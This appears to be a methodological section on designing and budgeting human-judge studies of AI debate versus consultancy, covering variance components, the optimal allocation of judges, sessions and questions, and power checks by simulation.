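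When there is too little data to estimate a variance, the software often reports it as exactly zero and warns of a "singular fit". In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each judge answered four questions and each question went to about four judges. Some of their full models gave singular fits, and others failed to converge. A zero from such a model is poor evidence that judges or questions are alike, so a planner shouldn't enter it in the formula.

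Sharing transcripts between judges also affects the variance estimates. If all judges of a question read the same debate and the honest debater argues badly in it, debate will appear to help less on that question, and τ_K² will include this effect. If every session has a new transcript, the variation in how well the honest debater argues is part of the session noise instead. This could matter a lot, since Khan and colleagues found that poor choice of quotations by the correct debater contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. A pilot with static debates therefore won't give the right variances for a study with interactive ones.

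### What published spreads can tell

Even without the raw data, a planner can sometimes put a lower limit on τ_J. Suppose judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points in debate and 12 in consultancy. If every judge gained the same amount from debate, the two standard deviations would be equal, so the gains must vary. The standard deviation of the gains must be at least 12 − 5 = 7 points, and it is exactly 7 only if judges' accuracies under the two protocols are perfectly correlated.

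Khan and colleagues plotted each judge's accuracy and found that judges varied less in debate than in consultancy. They attribute the difference to sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, where some judges did far worse than others. But part of the difference is due to chance. Each judge gave about 23 verdicts under each protocol, so 21 equally accurate judges would still show a spread of about 7 points at the debate accuracy of 88% and about 9 points at the consultancy accuracy of 78%. The planner has to remove this chance variation from both spreads before comparing them.

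Rahman and colleagues released their data, which include 51 judges who worked under both consultancy and debate. An analyst could use them to calculate each judge's gain from debate and estimate directly how much the gains vary between judges. With about seven consultancies and nine debates per judge, chance alone would give these gains a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the data could reveal large differences between judges but not small ones. All the consultancies also came before the debates, so differences in how fast judges learned would look like differences in how much they gained from debate.

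### Variance components in a study with 106 judges

The second study by Recchia and colleagues is unusual in reporting how much judges and questions varied. Judges used a slider to give probabilities before and after seeing the AI's answer and doing research. The study's model converts the probability they gave to the correct answer into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 95% becomes 2.94. On this scale, the model estimates a standard deviation of 0.29 between judges and 0.85 between questions.

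To turn these figures into intraclass correlations, the planner also needs the residual variance from the linear model, since a stated probability is a continuous outcome. The value analysts conventionally use in a logistic model of right and wrong verdicts, π²/3 (about 3.29), is the variance of the standard logistic distribution and doesn't apply here.

A reader can work out this variance from the reported standard errors. The model covers 97 judges, because nine others had not answered the background questions it uses. If half of the 97 judges were in the control group, that group supplied about 2,330 pairs of before-and-after probabilities. The standard error of the group's average change is the residual standard deviation times √(2/2,330). Recchia and colleagues report a standard error of 0.043, which implies a residual standard deviation of about 1.47. The standard error for the difference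 in change between the groups, 0.060, implies about 1.45.

| Component | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.29 | 0.08 | 3% |
| Questions | 0.85 | 0.72 | 24% |
| Residual | about 1.47 | about 2.16 | 73% |

With π²/3 as the residual, judges would have accounted for 2% of the variance and questions for 18%. Either way, questions vary much more than judges. But a planner can't put these shares directly into the formulas for accuracy, because the shares describe stated probabilities and combine answers from before and after the judges had help.

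Judges did differ in their final probabilities taken alone. Their average log-odds over the 48 questions had a standard deviation across judges of 0.51 in the group with guidelines and 0.56 in the control group, while residual noise of 1.47 would account for only about 0.21 (1.47/√48). Much of this variation may reflect how extreme the judges' probabilities were rather than how accurate the judges were. If two judges are each right 74% of the time, but one always puts 80% on the answer they prefer and the other puts 95%, their average log-odds for the correct answer are 0.67 and 1.41.

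Accuracy varied remarkably little. The standard deviation of judges' scores was 0.06 with guidelines and 0.04 without. If every judge had a 74% chance of getting each question right, independently, chance alone would spread their scores by

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 48) = 0.063.

So the observed spread is no larger than chance would produce among identical judges, and in the control group it is clearly smaller.

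The explanation is that all judges had the same questions. A question that everyone gets right adds one point to every score, and one that everyone gets wrong adds nothing to any score, so neither makes the scores differ. If V is the variance of the success rate between questions, the chance variance of a score is

[p(1 − p) − V] / 48.

If success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points between questions, the benchmark falls from 0.063 to 0.052. At 34 points it falls to 0.040, the figure for the control group. Compared with 0.040, the spread of 0.06 in the other group could include real differences of four or five points between judges, perhaps because some used the guidelines better than others. This is only weak evidence, because the spreads are rounded to two decimals.

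The spread in success rates could easily be this size because judges tended to trust the AI's answer, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions. If all judges had followed it every time, they would all have scored 75%, with no spread. A small spread can therefore mean that judges are deferring to the same adviser, and it is weak evidence of how they would do on their own.

Ten further judges answered the questions without AI help. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as the other judges', but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. After subtracting the higher benchmark for chance variation, a standard deviation of about ten points remains. If these ten people came from the same population as the other judges, the effect of seeing the AI's answer must have varied by roughly ten points between judges, even though its average was close to zero. Recchia and colleagues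 likewise suggest that individual differences may affect how useful AI help is. But they recruited this group separately from the randomised trial, and ten judges are too few to estimate spread reliably.

### How uncertain pilot estimates are

Estimating a standard deviation takes far more data than estimating an average. If n judges are a random sample and their true values follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from the estimate times √((n − 1)/χ²_high) to the estimate times √((n − 1)/χ²_low), where χ²_high and χ²_low cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

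The table applies this to a pilot that estimates τ_J at 15 points. The last column gives the judge floor, or minimum number of judges, for a ten-point effect.

| Judges in the pilot | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Range for τ_J | Range for the judge floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 9 to 43 points | 7 to 146 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 10 to 27 points | 9 to 59 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 11 to 22 points | 11 to 38 |
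| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 13 to 19 points | 13 to 28 |

The range for the floor is wide because the floor depends on the square of τ_J. After a pilot with five judges, an analyst can hardly tell whether the study needs seven judges or 146. The same multiples apply to τ_K and the number of questions in the pilot. These intervals are also too narrow, since they assume the analyst observes each judge's true gain. In practice, session noise widens them, especially when each judge does only a few sessions.

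A planner should therefore use a low, a middle and a high value for each variance, and prefer a design that performs acceptably across the range to one that is ideal for the middle values. If the budget cannot cover a design based on the top of the interval, a reasonable compromise is to plan for the value that the true standard deviation would exceed only one time in five. This is about 1.18 times the estimate from a pilot with 20 judges and 1.56 times the estimate from a pilot with five.

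Knowledge of the task can narrow the range. If no judge would do worse than a coin toss under either protocol, gains must lie between −50 and +50 points. The planner can then safely rule out a standard deviation of 43 points, because it would require debate to move most judges from near 50% accuracy to near 100%, or the reverse.

### Filtering judges

Most studies select their judges, which changes both the variance and the population the result applies to. Khan and colleagues kept judges who agreed with the others and explained their verdicts well. They avoided selecting by accuracy because that would have used the correct answers to tune the method. But selecting for agreement removes the people who differ most, so the remaining 21 judges probably varied less than the original 30.

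Screening judges can have a large effect. Suppose skill follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 13 points, and a perfect test removes the worst 30% of candidates, the same share as in that study. The standard deviation then falls to about 9 points, and average accuracy rises by about 6 points. A real test measures skill imperfectly, so both changes would be smaller. Screening lets a study reach the same precision with fewer judges, but each judge costs more, and the conclusion applies only to people who would pass the test.

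A planner should therefore apply the same filter in the pilot and the main study. Variances from carefully chosen freelancers will probably be too small for a study with unscreened online workers, who may differ much more in effort. The filter should also be the same for both protocols. Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 judges for their debates partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well in the earlier consultancies. Comparing all 68 consultancy judges with these 51 would mix the effect of debate with the effect of selection, so an estimate of τ_J from these data should use only the judges who judged under both protocols.

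## Calculating the best split of the budget

A planner who has prices and variances can find the best split with a short calculation. If judges and sessions are the only costs, the calculation reduces to a formula that survey statisticians have long used.

### Sessions per judge when questions are cheap

Suppose that each judge works under one protocol, and that questions cost so little that every judge can have different ones. Differences between questions then simply add to the noise in single sessions. With half of the J judges under each protocol, the variance of D is 4s²/N times the design effect, or

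(4s²/J) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

A judge who does m sessions costs c_J + m·c_s, so a budget of C pays for C/(c_J + m·c_s) judges. Putting this in place of J gives

(4s²/C) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] × (c_J + m·c_s).

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and two of them depend on m. The term ρ·c_s·m rises with m, because longer workloads leave money for fewer judges. The term (1 − ρ)·c_J/m falls with m, because each judge's noise averages out over more sessions. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which is at

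m* = √[(c_J/c_s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

Rahman and colleagues' screening survey cost about 7.4 times as much per judge as one session would at the survey's pay rate plus fees. At that price ratio, the best number of sessions per judge, m*, is about 12 for ρ = 0.05, 8 for ρ = 0.10 and 5 for ρ = 0.20.

The budget C doesn't appear in the formula for sessions per judge, so it affects only the number of judges. A planner whose grant doubles should therefore hire twice as many judges rather than give the same judges twice as many sessions. With ρ = 0.10 and costs of $29 per judge and $3.90 per session, the best split is 8 sessions per judge, and a budget of $2,000 pays for 33 judges while $4,000 pays for 66.

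Raudenbush (1997), in *Statistical Analysis and Optimal Design for Cluster Randomized Trials*, derived the same formula for experiments that assign whole clusters, such as schools or clinics, to a treatment. A judge corresponds to a school, and a session to a pupil. He notes that the result matches one in William Cochran's 1977 textbook on survey sampling, for surveys that draw clusters and then people within them. In his example, the budget is 500 times the price of one person and ρ is 0.10. If a cluster costs as much as 2 people, the best design has 80 clusters of 4, and if it costs as much as 50 people, the best design has 7 clusters of 21. The variance of the estimated treatment effect is about five times as large in the second case, so very expensive clusters reduce precision even with the best split.

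The rule also holds for crossover trials, in which each cluster receives both treatments in turn. *Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026) gives a similar square-root formula for the number of participants per cluster in each period, and the budget again affects only the number of clusters.

For judges who work under both protocols, the closest precedent is Raudenbush and Liu (2000), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*, who studied trials that compare two treatments at every site. What matters there is how much the treatment effect varies between sites, not how much the sites differ in general. In the notation for judges, the formula becomes

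m* = √[(c_J/c_s) × 4σ²/τ_J²].

Judges' general skill cancels out in this design, so hiring more judges brings less benefit and each judge should usually do more sessions. With the same price ratio of 7.4, an ICC of 0.10 and a protocol effect that varies between judges with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best workload is about 14 sessions per judge, compared with 8 when each judge works under one protocol.

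A study that also measures how much the gain varies between judges needs even more sessions per judge. In one of Raudenbush and Liu's examples, the best design for detecting the average effect has 17 sites with 20 participants each. It has 81% power to detect an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but only 34% power to detect that the effect varies between sites.

### Judges, sessions and questions together

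When questions also cost money, the planner has three quantities to choose. For a counterbalanced study, the variance of D is

A/J + B/N + T/K, with A = τ_J², B = 4σ² and T = τ_K²,

and the budget is

C = J·c_J + N·c_s + K·c_K.

At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance by the same amount whichever input it buys. Otherwise the planner could do better by moving a dollar from one input to another. One more judge reduces A/J by about A/J², so a dollar spent on judges reduces it by A/(J²·c_J). Doing the same for sessions and questions gives the condition

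A/(J²·c_J) = B/(N²·c_s) = T/(K²·c_K).

Taking square roots and rearranging shows that spending on each input should be proportional to √(variance term × unit price). If S is the sum of the three square roots,

S = √(A·c_J) + √(B·c_s) + √(T·c_K),

then judges should get the fraction √(A·c_J)/S of the budget, and likewise for sessions and questions. The smallest variance that the budget can buy is S²/C.

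For example, suppose the budget is $10,000, and each judge costs $150, each session $10 and each question $40. The protocol effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between judges (τ_J = 0.10) and 20 points between questions (τ_K = 0.20), and session noise has variance σ² = 0.15.

| Input | Variance term × price | Square root | Spending | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 | 1.22 | $2,480 | 16.5 |
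| Sessions | 0.60 × 10 = 6.0 | 2.45 | $4,960 | 496 |
| Questions | 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 | 1.26 | $2,560 | 64 |

The best plan has 16 or 17 judges, 64 questions and 30 sessions per judge. The square roots sum to 4.94, so the standard error is 4.94/√10,000 = 0.049, or 4.9 points. With the usual multiplier of 2.8, the study could detect an effect of about 14 points with 80% power. Detecting a 10-point effect would take a budget of about $19,100, because the variance is inversely proportional to the budget.

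Because of the square root, when the price of a question rises, the best plan has fewer questions but spends more on them in total. If a question cost $80 instead of $40, the best number of questions would fall from 64 to 41, but spending on them would rise from $2,560 to about $3,270.

### How much a wrong split costs

The split does not need to match the calculated optimum exactly. The plans in the next table all use the same 64 questions but divide the remaining $7,440 differently between judges and sessions. The last column shows how much larger the whole budget would have to be for each plan to match the precision of the best one.

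| Sessions per judge | Judges | Standard error | Extra budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.8 | 5.5 points | 22% |
| 15 | 24.8 | 5.1 points | 8% |
| 20 | 21.3 | 5.0 points | 3% |
| 30 | 16.5 | 4.9 points | none |
| 40 | 13.5 | 5.0 points | 1% |
| 60 | 9.9 | 5.1 points | 8% |

Halving or doubling the workload wastes only 8% of the budget. *Optimal design of cluster randomized crossover trials with a continuous outcome* calls a design highly efficient if its variance is within about 5% of the minimum. Any workload from 18 to 52 sessions per judge would meet that standard. Errors in the number of questions waste somewhat more of the budget. If each judge does 30 sessions and the money left after paying for questions goes to judges and their sessions, the standard error is 5.3 points with 32 questions and 5.5 points with 128.

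A planner can therefore round the numbers to make the study easy to run. For example, 16 judges could work in two counterbalanced groups of eight, with 30 questions for each group. This plan uses 60 questions and 480 sessions, costs $9,600 and has a standard error of 5.0 points. The remaining $400 can pay for a replacement if a judge drops out.

The split also depends on variances that pilot studies estimate poorly. One way to handle this is a maximin design, which makes the worst plausible case as good as possible. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* obtains it by using the largest plausible values of the variances and the intraclass correlation. Suppose the planner in the example thinks that τ_J is probably 10 points but could be 20. Planning for 20 gives about 26 judges, 15 sessions each and 51 questions. If τ_J is 10 points, this plan has a standard error of 5.2 points,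 compared with 4.9 for the plan made for 10. If τ_J is 20 points, it has a standard error of 6.2, compared with 6.5 for the plan made for 10.

### Spending the next $1,000

The condition for the best split also helps a planner who has a draft budget and a little more money to spend. The planner can divide each term of the variance by the money already assigned to that input, then spend the next dollar where the ratio is largest, because the ratio equals the reduction in variance per dollar. For judges, it is A/J divided by J·c_J, or A/(J²·c_J).

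At the same prices and variances as before, a draft design with 12 judges, 20 sessions per judge and 40 questions costs $5,800 and has a standard error of 6.6 points.

| Input | Term of the variance | Money assigned | Reduction per extra dollar (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.00083 | $1,800 | 0.46 |
| Sessions | 0.00250 | $2,400 | 1.04 |
| Questions | 0.00100 | $1,600 | 0.63 |

The next dollar should go to sessions. The advantage of adding sessions shrinks as their number grows, so a planner with a large sum should apply the rule in steps of perhaps $100. In this case, the first $700 should go to sessions and the last $300 partly to questions.

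The next table compares four ways to spend the whole $1,000 at once and shows how the results change with the inputs. "Judges only" means hiring more judges before the study starts and sharing the planned 240 sessions among them. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, given to two decimals because some differences are small.

| Inputs | Judges only | Judges with 20 sessions each | Sessions for the same judges | Questions |
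|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.35 | 6.08 | **6.00** | 6.28 |
| τ_J = 20 points instead of 10 | **7.51** | 7.56 | 7.81 | 8.03 |
| τ_K = 30 points instead of 20 | 7.27 | 7.03 | 6.96 | **6.87** |
| Sessions at $28 instead of $10 | 6.35 | 6.31 | 6.33 | **6.28** |

Doubling τ_J makes judges the best purchase. In the draft plan, spending all $1,000 on judges breaks even with spending it all on sessions when τ_J is about 16 points. Questions become the best purchase when the protocol effect varies more between questions. They are also the best purchase when each session costs $28, as in the second wave of Recchia and colleagues' second study, but the four options are then practically equal, so the planner can choose whichever is easiest to arrange.

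A low price doesn't make an input worth buying if its term in the variance is already small. If judges cost only $20 each, $1,000 would pay for 50 more, but the standard error would fall only to 6.1 points. The draft would then have 62 judges with about four sessions each, and most of the remaining variance would come from session noise and the small number of questions.

The plan can also make some ways of spending the budget impossible. If the draft had only 20 questions, each of the 12 judges would already be answering all of them, so the planner would have to add questions before any judge could do another session.

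### How many judges should see each question

The best number of judges per question, r, comes from the same condition:

r* = N/K = √[(c_K/c_s) × 4σ²/τ_K²].

In the $10,000 example, the best number of judges per question is 7.7, so the rounded plan uses eight. Like the best number of sessions per judge, this number doesn't depend on the budget. It rises with the price of a question and with session noise, and falls as the protocol effect varies more between questions.

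The price of questions strongly affects r*, the best number of verdicts to collect per question. With the same variances as in the example, r* is about two if a question from an existing dataset costs $1 to prepare and a session costs $3.90. If experts write and check each question for $267 and a session costs $28, r* is about 12.

When questions are nearly free, the formula gives values below one, so the planner has to choose between one judge per question and two. Using two judges cancels out the question's difficulty, but using one covers twice as many questions with the same number of sessions. Two judges give a lower variance if the standard deviation of difficulty is more than half of τ_K, which is ten points when τ_K = 20 points. Hard questions in oversight studies probably differ by more than that, so two judges per question is a sensible minimum.

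#### Evidence from machine translation

Researchers who pay people to rate AI output face a similar choice, which Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in 13 to 15 systems' translations of 181 documents, with three translators rating each document. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured how often all the significant differences between systems in one simulated study went in the same direction in another.

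With the total number of ratings fixed, studies with one rater per translation gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two raters per translation and half as many documents. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a single rating per item. This agrees with the formula, because their budget limits the number of ratings but not the number of documents. The second ratings also came from the same pool of raters, so the comparison was between more documents and repeated ratings of the same documents. Riley and colleagues warn that the balance of noise may differ in other tasks, and that their experienced raters may not resemble non-experts.

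They also recommend having the same person rate every system's translation of a document. They found that this made rankings much more stable, because a strict rater then affects all systems alike. In their English–German data, it roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations at random. Oversight studies have to rely on counterbalancing instead, because a judge can't answer the same question under both protocols.

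#### Ratings budgets that track each rater

More recent work on rating budgets gives nearly the opposite advice. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier papers from the same year, by overlapping groups of researchers, which found that adding ratings per item often helped more than adding items. Both papers treated ratings of different items as independent. Pandita and colleagues asked how many ratings a study needs to distinguish a model that matches human raters from one whose answers contain random changes. They resampled existing datasets, sometimes drawing new raters for each item and sometimes tracking each rater across items.

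Tracking the raters required larger budgets. In a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, a comparison based on accuracy needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For a measure that compares the full spread of human answers with the model's, the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. In a dataset of conversations rated for safety, the best number rose from 40 to 100, the largest that Pandita and colleagues tried. These numbers are rough because each is the value on a coarse grid that gave the lowest p-value at one budget.

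For oversight studies, the conflict with the advice from machine translation is smaller than it looks. In the safety dataset, 123 people rated all 350 conversations. Sampling more ratings per conversation from such a dataset also brings in more people, so the apparent benefit of overlap may come from having more raters. The term A/J in the formula for D depends on the total number of judges, not on how many judge each question. A planner who worries about differences between judges can therefore hire 30 judges instead of 15 and give each half the work, without sending any question to more people.

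The best number of ratings per question also depends on what the ratings are for. When raters judge whether a comment is toxic, their disagreement can be what the study measures, and a single rating reveals little about it. Oversight studies instead average right and wrong verdicts over many questions. On the toxicity data, the best design for accuracy had one rating per comment, whether or not Pandita and colleagues tracked the raters. But accuracy there means agreement with the most common human answer, and on the safety data the best design for accuracy had 40 ratings per item. Their results therefore support having more judges, but give little reason to send each question with a known answer to dozens of them.

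#### Giving some questions more judges than others

The calculation so far gives every question the same number of judges. A planner might instead assign more judges to questions whose verdicts are likely to be noisy. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined a related problem with datasets in which three people labelled the emotion in each line of a dialogue. It measured how much seeing one person's label helps to predict another's for the same line.

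On all three datasets, a second label reduced the prediction error by only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Wen and colleagues also restate a classical result from allocation theory, which is the marginal rule applied to single questions. If each extra label helps less than the one before, the best method is to give the next label to whichever item would gain most from it.

To allocate judges unevenly, a planner must know in advance which items would gain most from extra judges. Wen and colleagues could predict this on two of their three datasets, and uneven allocation beat equal allocation only on those two. Their study was about predicting labels rather than comparing two protocols, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. A planner without a large pilot has little basis for such predictions and should give each question about the same number of judges. If the numbers do differ, the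 analyst must keep the questions with the most judges from dominating the average. Otherwise, the result will describe the noisiest questions rather than the whole set.

### What the formulas leave out

#### No judge can see a question twice

The formulas assume there are always enough questions to fill a judge's workload. In the $10,000 example, each judge does 30 sessions and there are 64 questions. With a smaller budget, the best workload stays at 30 sessions but the number of questions falls, and below about $4,700 there are fewer than 30 questions. For $3,000, the formula gives about five judges, 19 questions and 30 sessions per judge, which is impossible unless judges repeat questions.

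The best the planner can do is to have every judge answer every question. The number of sessions is then J × K, and the planner minimises

A/J + T/K + B/(J·K)

subject to J·c_J + K·c_K + J·K·c_s = C. Trying each whole number of judges is the easiest way to solve this. For $3,000, the answer is 6 judges and 21 questions, with a standard error of 9.1 points. The impossible plan would have given 9.0, so ruling out repeats costs very little here.

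Educational testing has the same problem when several raters mark every answer to a set of essay questions. Sanders, Theunissen and Baas (1989) solved it for separate prices per question, per rater and per rating in *Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources*. They aimed to maximise the share of the variance in students' scores that reflects real differences between students, which requires minimising an expression of the same form.

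#### Whole numbers

In Sanders and colleagues' example, the budget is $3,000, each question costs $40, and having one rater mark all the answers to one question costs $80. The calculation gives 8.8 questions and 3.8 raters. Rounding to 9 and 4 would cost $3,240, which is over the budget. They searched the neighbouring whole numbers and found that the best plan is 8 questions and 4 raters, which costs $2,880. Using 9 questions and 3 raters instead lowers the cost to $2,520 and reduces the share of variance due to real differences only slightly, from 0.834 to 0.819.

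More than one plan may also be best. Sanders and Eggen (1991), in *The Optimum Allocation Of Measurements In Balanced Random Effects Models*, repeated the example with free questions and found that 9 questions with 4 raters and 12 questions with 3 raters were equally precise at the same cost. A planner can then choose on other grounds, such as whether a fourth rater is available. The need for whole numbers matters most in small studies, where one judge is a large part of the budget. Counterbalancing also requires the judges and questions in each group to divide evenly between the protocols.

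#### The number of judges and the significance test

The multiplier of 2.8 is too small for a study with few judges, because the threshold for significance in Raudenbush and Liu's test rises as the number of sites falls. When two designs have the same standard error, this favours the one with more judges over the one with more questions per judge.

In the table for the $10,000 budget, 25 judges with 15 sessions each and 10 judges with 60 sessions each both give a standard error of 5.1 points. If the significance threshold is based on the number of judges, the study with 25 can detect an effect of about 15 points with 80% power, and the study with 10 can detect one of about 16. The exact threshold also depends on the questions, and right-or-wrong verdicts add complications that a simulation handles better. But a planner who is unsure should prefer somewhat more judges than the formula gives.

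#### Fatigue and learning

The formulas also assume that a judge's thirtieth session is as informative as the first. At 20 minutes per session, 30 sessions take ten hours, and tired judges may read less carefully or settle on a quick rule, such as trusting whoever quotes more. The planner could account for noisier verdicts by entering a larger σ², but these changes in judging may also alter the protocol effect. Suppose debate raises accuracy by ten points in each judge's first 20 sessions and not at all in the last ten. The study would then find an average effect of 6.7 points, and hiring more judges would only make that estimate more precise.

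Because the standard error changes little near the optimum, planners can limit sessions per judge to guard against fatigue without losing much precision. In the example, a limit of 15 sessions per judge raises the standard error from 4.9 to 5.1 points, and the same budget covers about 25 judges instead of 16 or 17. If a pilot shows that accuracy falls after a certain number of sessions, that number is a better limit than the one from the formula.

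The best workload can be longer when judges need practice. Judges who are new to debate may need several sessions to learn what to look for, and a study of trained judges should leave these sessions out of the comparison. The cost of the practice then counts as part of the cost of adding a judge. If the first five sessions are practice, a judge in the example costs $200 instead of $150, and the best workload rises from 30 to 35 sessions, not counting the practice.

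Judges may also keep learning during the main study. If all the consultancies come first, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' study, this learning makes debate look better than it is. Mixing the protocols throughout each judge's sessions, and varying the order between judges, prevents this without adding to the budget. It also lets the analyst compare the protocol effect in early and late sessions, to check whether more sessions per judge would still measure the same effect.

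## Checking the plan by simulation

The formulas assume a balanced study with outcomes on a continuous scale. A planner can check a real plan by generating artificial data sets with a known protocol effect, running the planned analysis on each, and counting how often it detects the effect. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend this approach because there is generally no practical formula for power in mixed models.

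Formulas work well when their assumptions hold. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) derives a sample-size formula for continuous outcomes and tests it on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of four noise levels. The formula predicted 90% power, and power in the simulations was between 88% and 90%. But oversight studies depart from these assumptions in several ways.

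### Complications in real studies

A verdict is either right or wrong, so its variance depends on the judge's accuracy. The variance is 0.24 for a judge who is right 60% of the time and 0.05 for one who is right 95% of the time. The second judge also has little room to improve. The formulas use one value of σ² for all judges and assume normally distributed gains, which is a poor description of judges whose accuracy is near 100%.

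Workloads may be unequal. Suppose 8 of 16 judges do 45 sessions each and the other 8 do 15 each. The average is still 30, but if every session counts equally, the judge term rises by 25%, as if the study had about 13 judges.

Some judges will drop out. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 67 of the 70 judges planned for the first wave finished, so the researchers recruited three extra judges for the second wave. Dropout can also upset the counterbalancing. If a judge leaves after ten debates and two consultancies, the estimate of that judge's gain depends heavily on those two consultancies.

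Questions often come in groups, such as several questions about the same story. If 60 questions come from 12 stories, and half of the question-by-protocol variance lies between stories, the questions give only as much precision as 20 unrelated ones. The planner can add these complications to a simulation with a few extra lines of code.

### Setting the protocol effect in log-odds

A simulation of right and wrong verdicts usually works in log-odds, because any log-odds value converts to a probability between 0 and 1. In Michael and colleagues' study, accuracy was 74% with consultancy, which is log-odds of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, and 84% with debate, which is ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66. The gap is about 0.61.

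The same gap in log-odds changes accuracy by different amounts for different judges. Adding 0.61 raises a judge from 60% to 73%, but raises one already at 95% only to 97%. A ten-point gain near the ceiling therefore needs a larger gap in log-odds, such as 1.21 to go from 85% to 95%.

The planner can convert a standard deviation from accuracy to log-odds by dividing it by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. At 80% average accuracy, a judge-by-protocol standard deviation of 10 points becomes about 0.6, and a question-by-protocol standard deviation of 20 points becomes about 1.25. This approximation gets worse as the standard deviations grow.

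Variation between judges and questions also pulls average accuracy towards 50%. Suppose that an average judge on an average question has log-odds of a correct answer of 1.05 with consultancy and 1.66 with debate, which correspond to accuracies of 74% and 84%. If the log-odds vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 1.3, average accuracy is only about 70% and 79%. To get averages of 74% and 84%, the planner has to raise the log-odds to about 1.32 and 2.09, which widens the gap between them from 0.61 to 0.77. The easiest check is to simulate one very large data set, compare its accuracies and spreads with the intended ones, and adjust the inputs until they match.

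### The procedure

1. Choose J, m and K, the average accuracy under each protocol, and the variances.
2. For each judge, draw a general skill and a personal protocol effect from normal distributions. For each question, draw a general difficulty and a protocol effect. If questions share source texts, draw effects for each text as well.
3. Assign questions and protocols to judges with the same script that will assign them in the real study.
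4. For each session, calculate the log-odds of a correct verdict as a + skill − difficulty + x(d + judge's effect + question's effect), where a is the overall level, d is the average protocol effect, and x is +½ for debate and −½ for consultancy. Convert the result to a probability and draw a right or wrong verdict.
5. Delete sessions to imitate dropout and unequal workloads.
6. Fit the planned analysis. Record the estimate, its standard error, the p-value and any warning or failure.
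7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 at least 1,000 times. Power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction.
8. Repeat the whole procedure for other values of J, m and K that cost the same.

The random draw in step 4 already adds session noise, so the planner shouldn't add σ² again. If the planner used 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy instead of +½ and −½, the personal effects would make debate sessions more variable than consultancy sessions. That would pull debate accuracy closer to 50% and create a difference between the protocols even when d is zero. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* (2024) uses the same symmetrical coding for its two conditions.

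The standard error of a simulated power estimate is √[power × (1 − power) / runs]. At 80% power and 1,000 runs, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The 95% margin is then about 2.5 points either way. *A power analysis framework to aid the design of robust semi-field vector control experiments* treats this as an acceptable compromise between precision and computing time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

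For step 8, the next table lists five plans that each cost about $10,000 at the earlier prices of $150 per judge, $10 per session and $40 per question. The power figures come from formula (b), with a true effect of 14 points and σ² = 0.15. For the middle variances, τ_J is 10 points and τ_K is 20 points. For the pessimistic ones, τ_J is 20 points and τ_K is 30 points.

| Judges | Sessions per judge | Questions | Power, middle variances | Power, pessimistic variances |
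|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 62 | 78% | 54% |
| 20 | 15 | 100 | 74% | 52% |
| 20 | 28 | 35 | 77% | 46% |
| 16 | 30 | 70 | 81% | 50% |
| 10 | 60 | 62 | 78% | 41% |

A sensible first step is to simulate the balanced version of one plan. If the result is far from the formula's figure, the code probably contains a mistake. The planner can then add dropout, grouped questions and other complications one at a time to see how much each one reduces power.

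With 1,000 simulation runs per plan, the difference between two power estimates near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the simulation can't reliably rank a plan at 78% against one at 81%. The drop from 78% to 41% for the plan with ten judges is far too large to be simulation error.

### Runs without an effect and with pessimistic variances

Before trusting the power estimate, the planner should set d to zero and run the simulation again. About 5% of the runs should then be significant. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of this rate is 0.7 percentage points, so a rate above about 6.5% suggests that the analysis gives too many false positives, which would also inflate its estimated power.

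This run should set only the average effect of debate to zero and keep the variances of that effect across judges and questions, so that debate helps on some questions and hurts on others. If the planner sets those variances to zero too, debate makes no difference to any judge on any question, and even an analysis that treats the questions as fixed will pass the check.

A high false-positive rate can also come from a test that assumes many judges. Standard software for logistic mixed models reports Wald z-tests, which use a threshold of 1.96 regardless of the number of judges. If most of the uncertainty comes from differences between judges, the false-positive rate is about 7% with 16 judges, 8% with 10 and 12% with 5. Using a threshold from the t distribution removes most of the excess over 5%.

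*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) fits five models that differ only in their random effects to each simulated data set. A planner can compare candidate analyses in the same way, by fitting them all to the same data. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) also measures false positives before power. It then raises the true effect until power exceeds 90%, and repeats the simulation at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of that effect. The resulting power curve is more useful than power at a single effect size, because the chosen size may be too optimistic.

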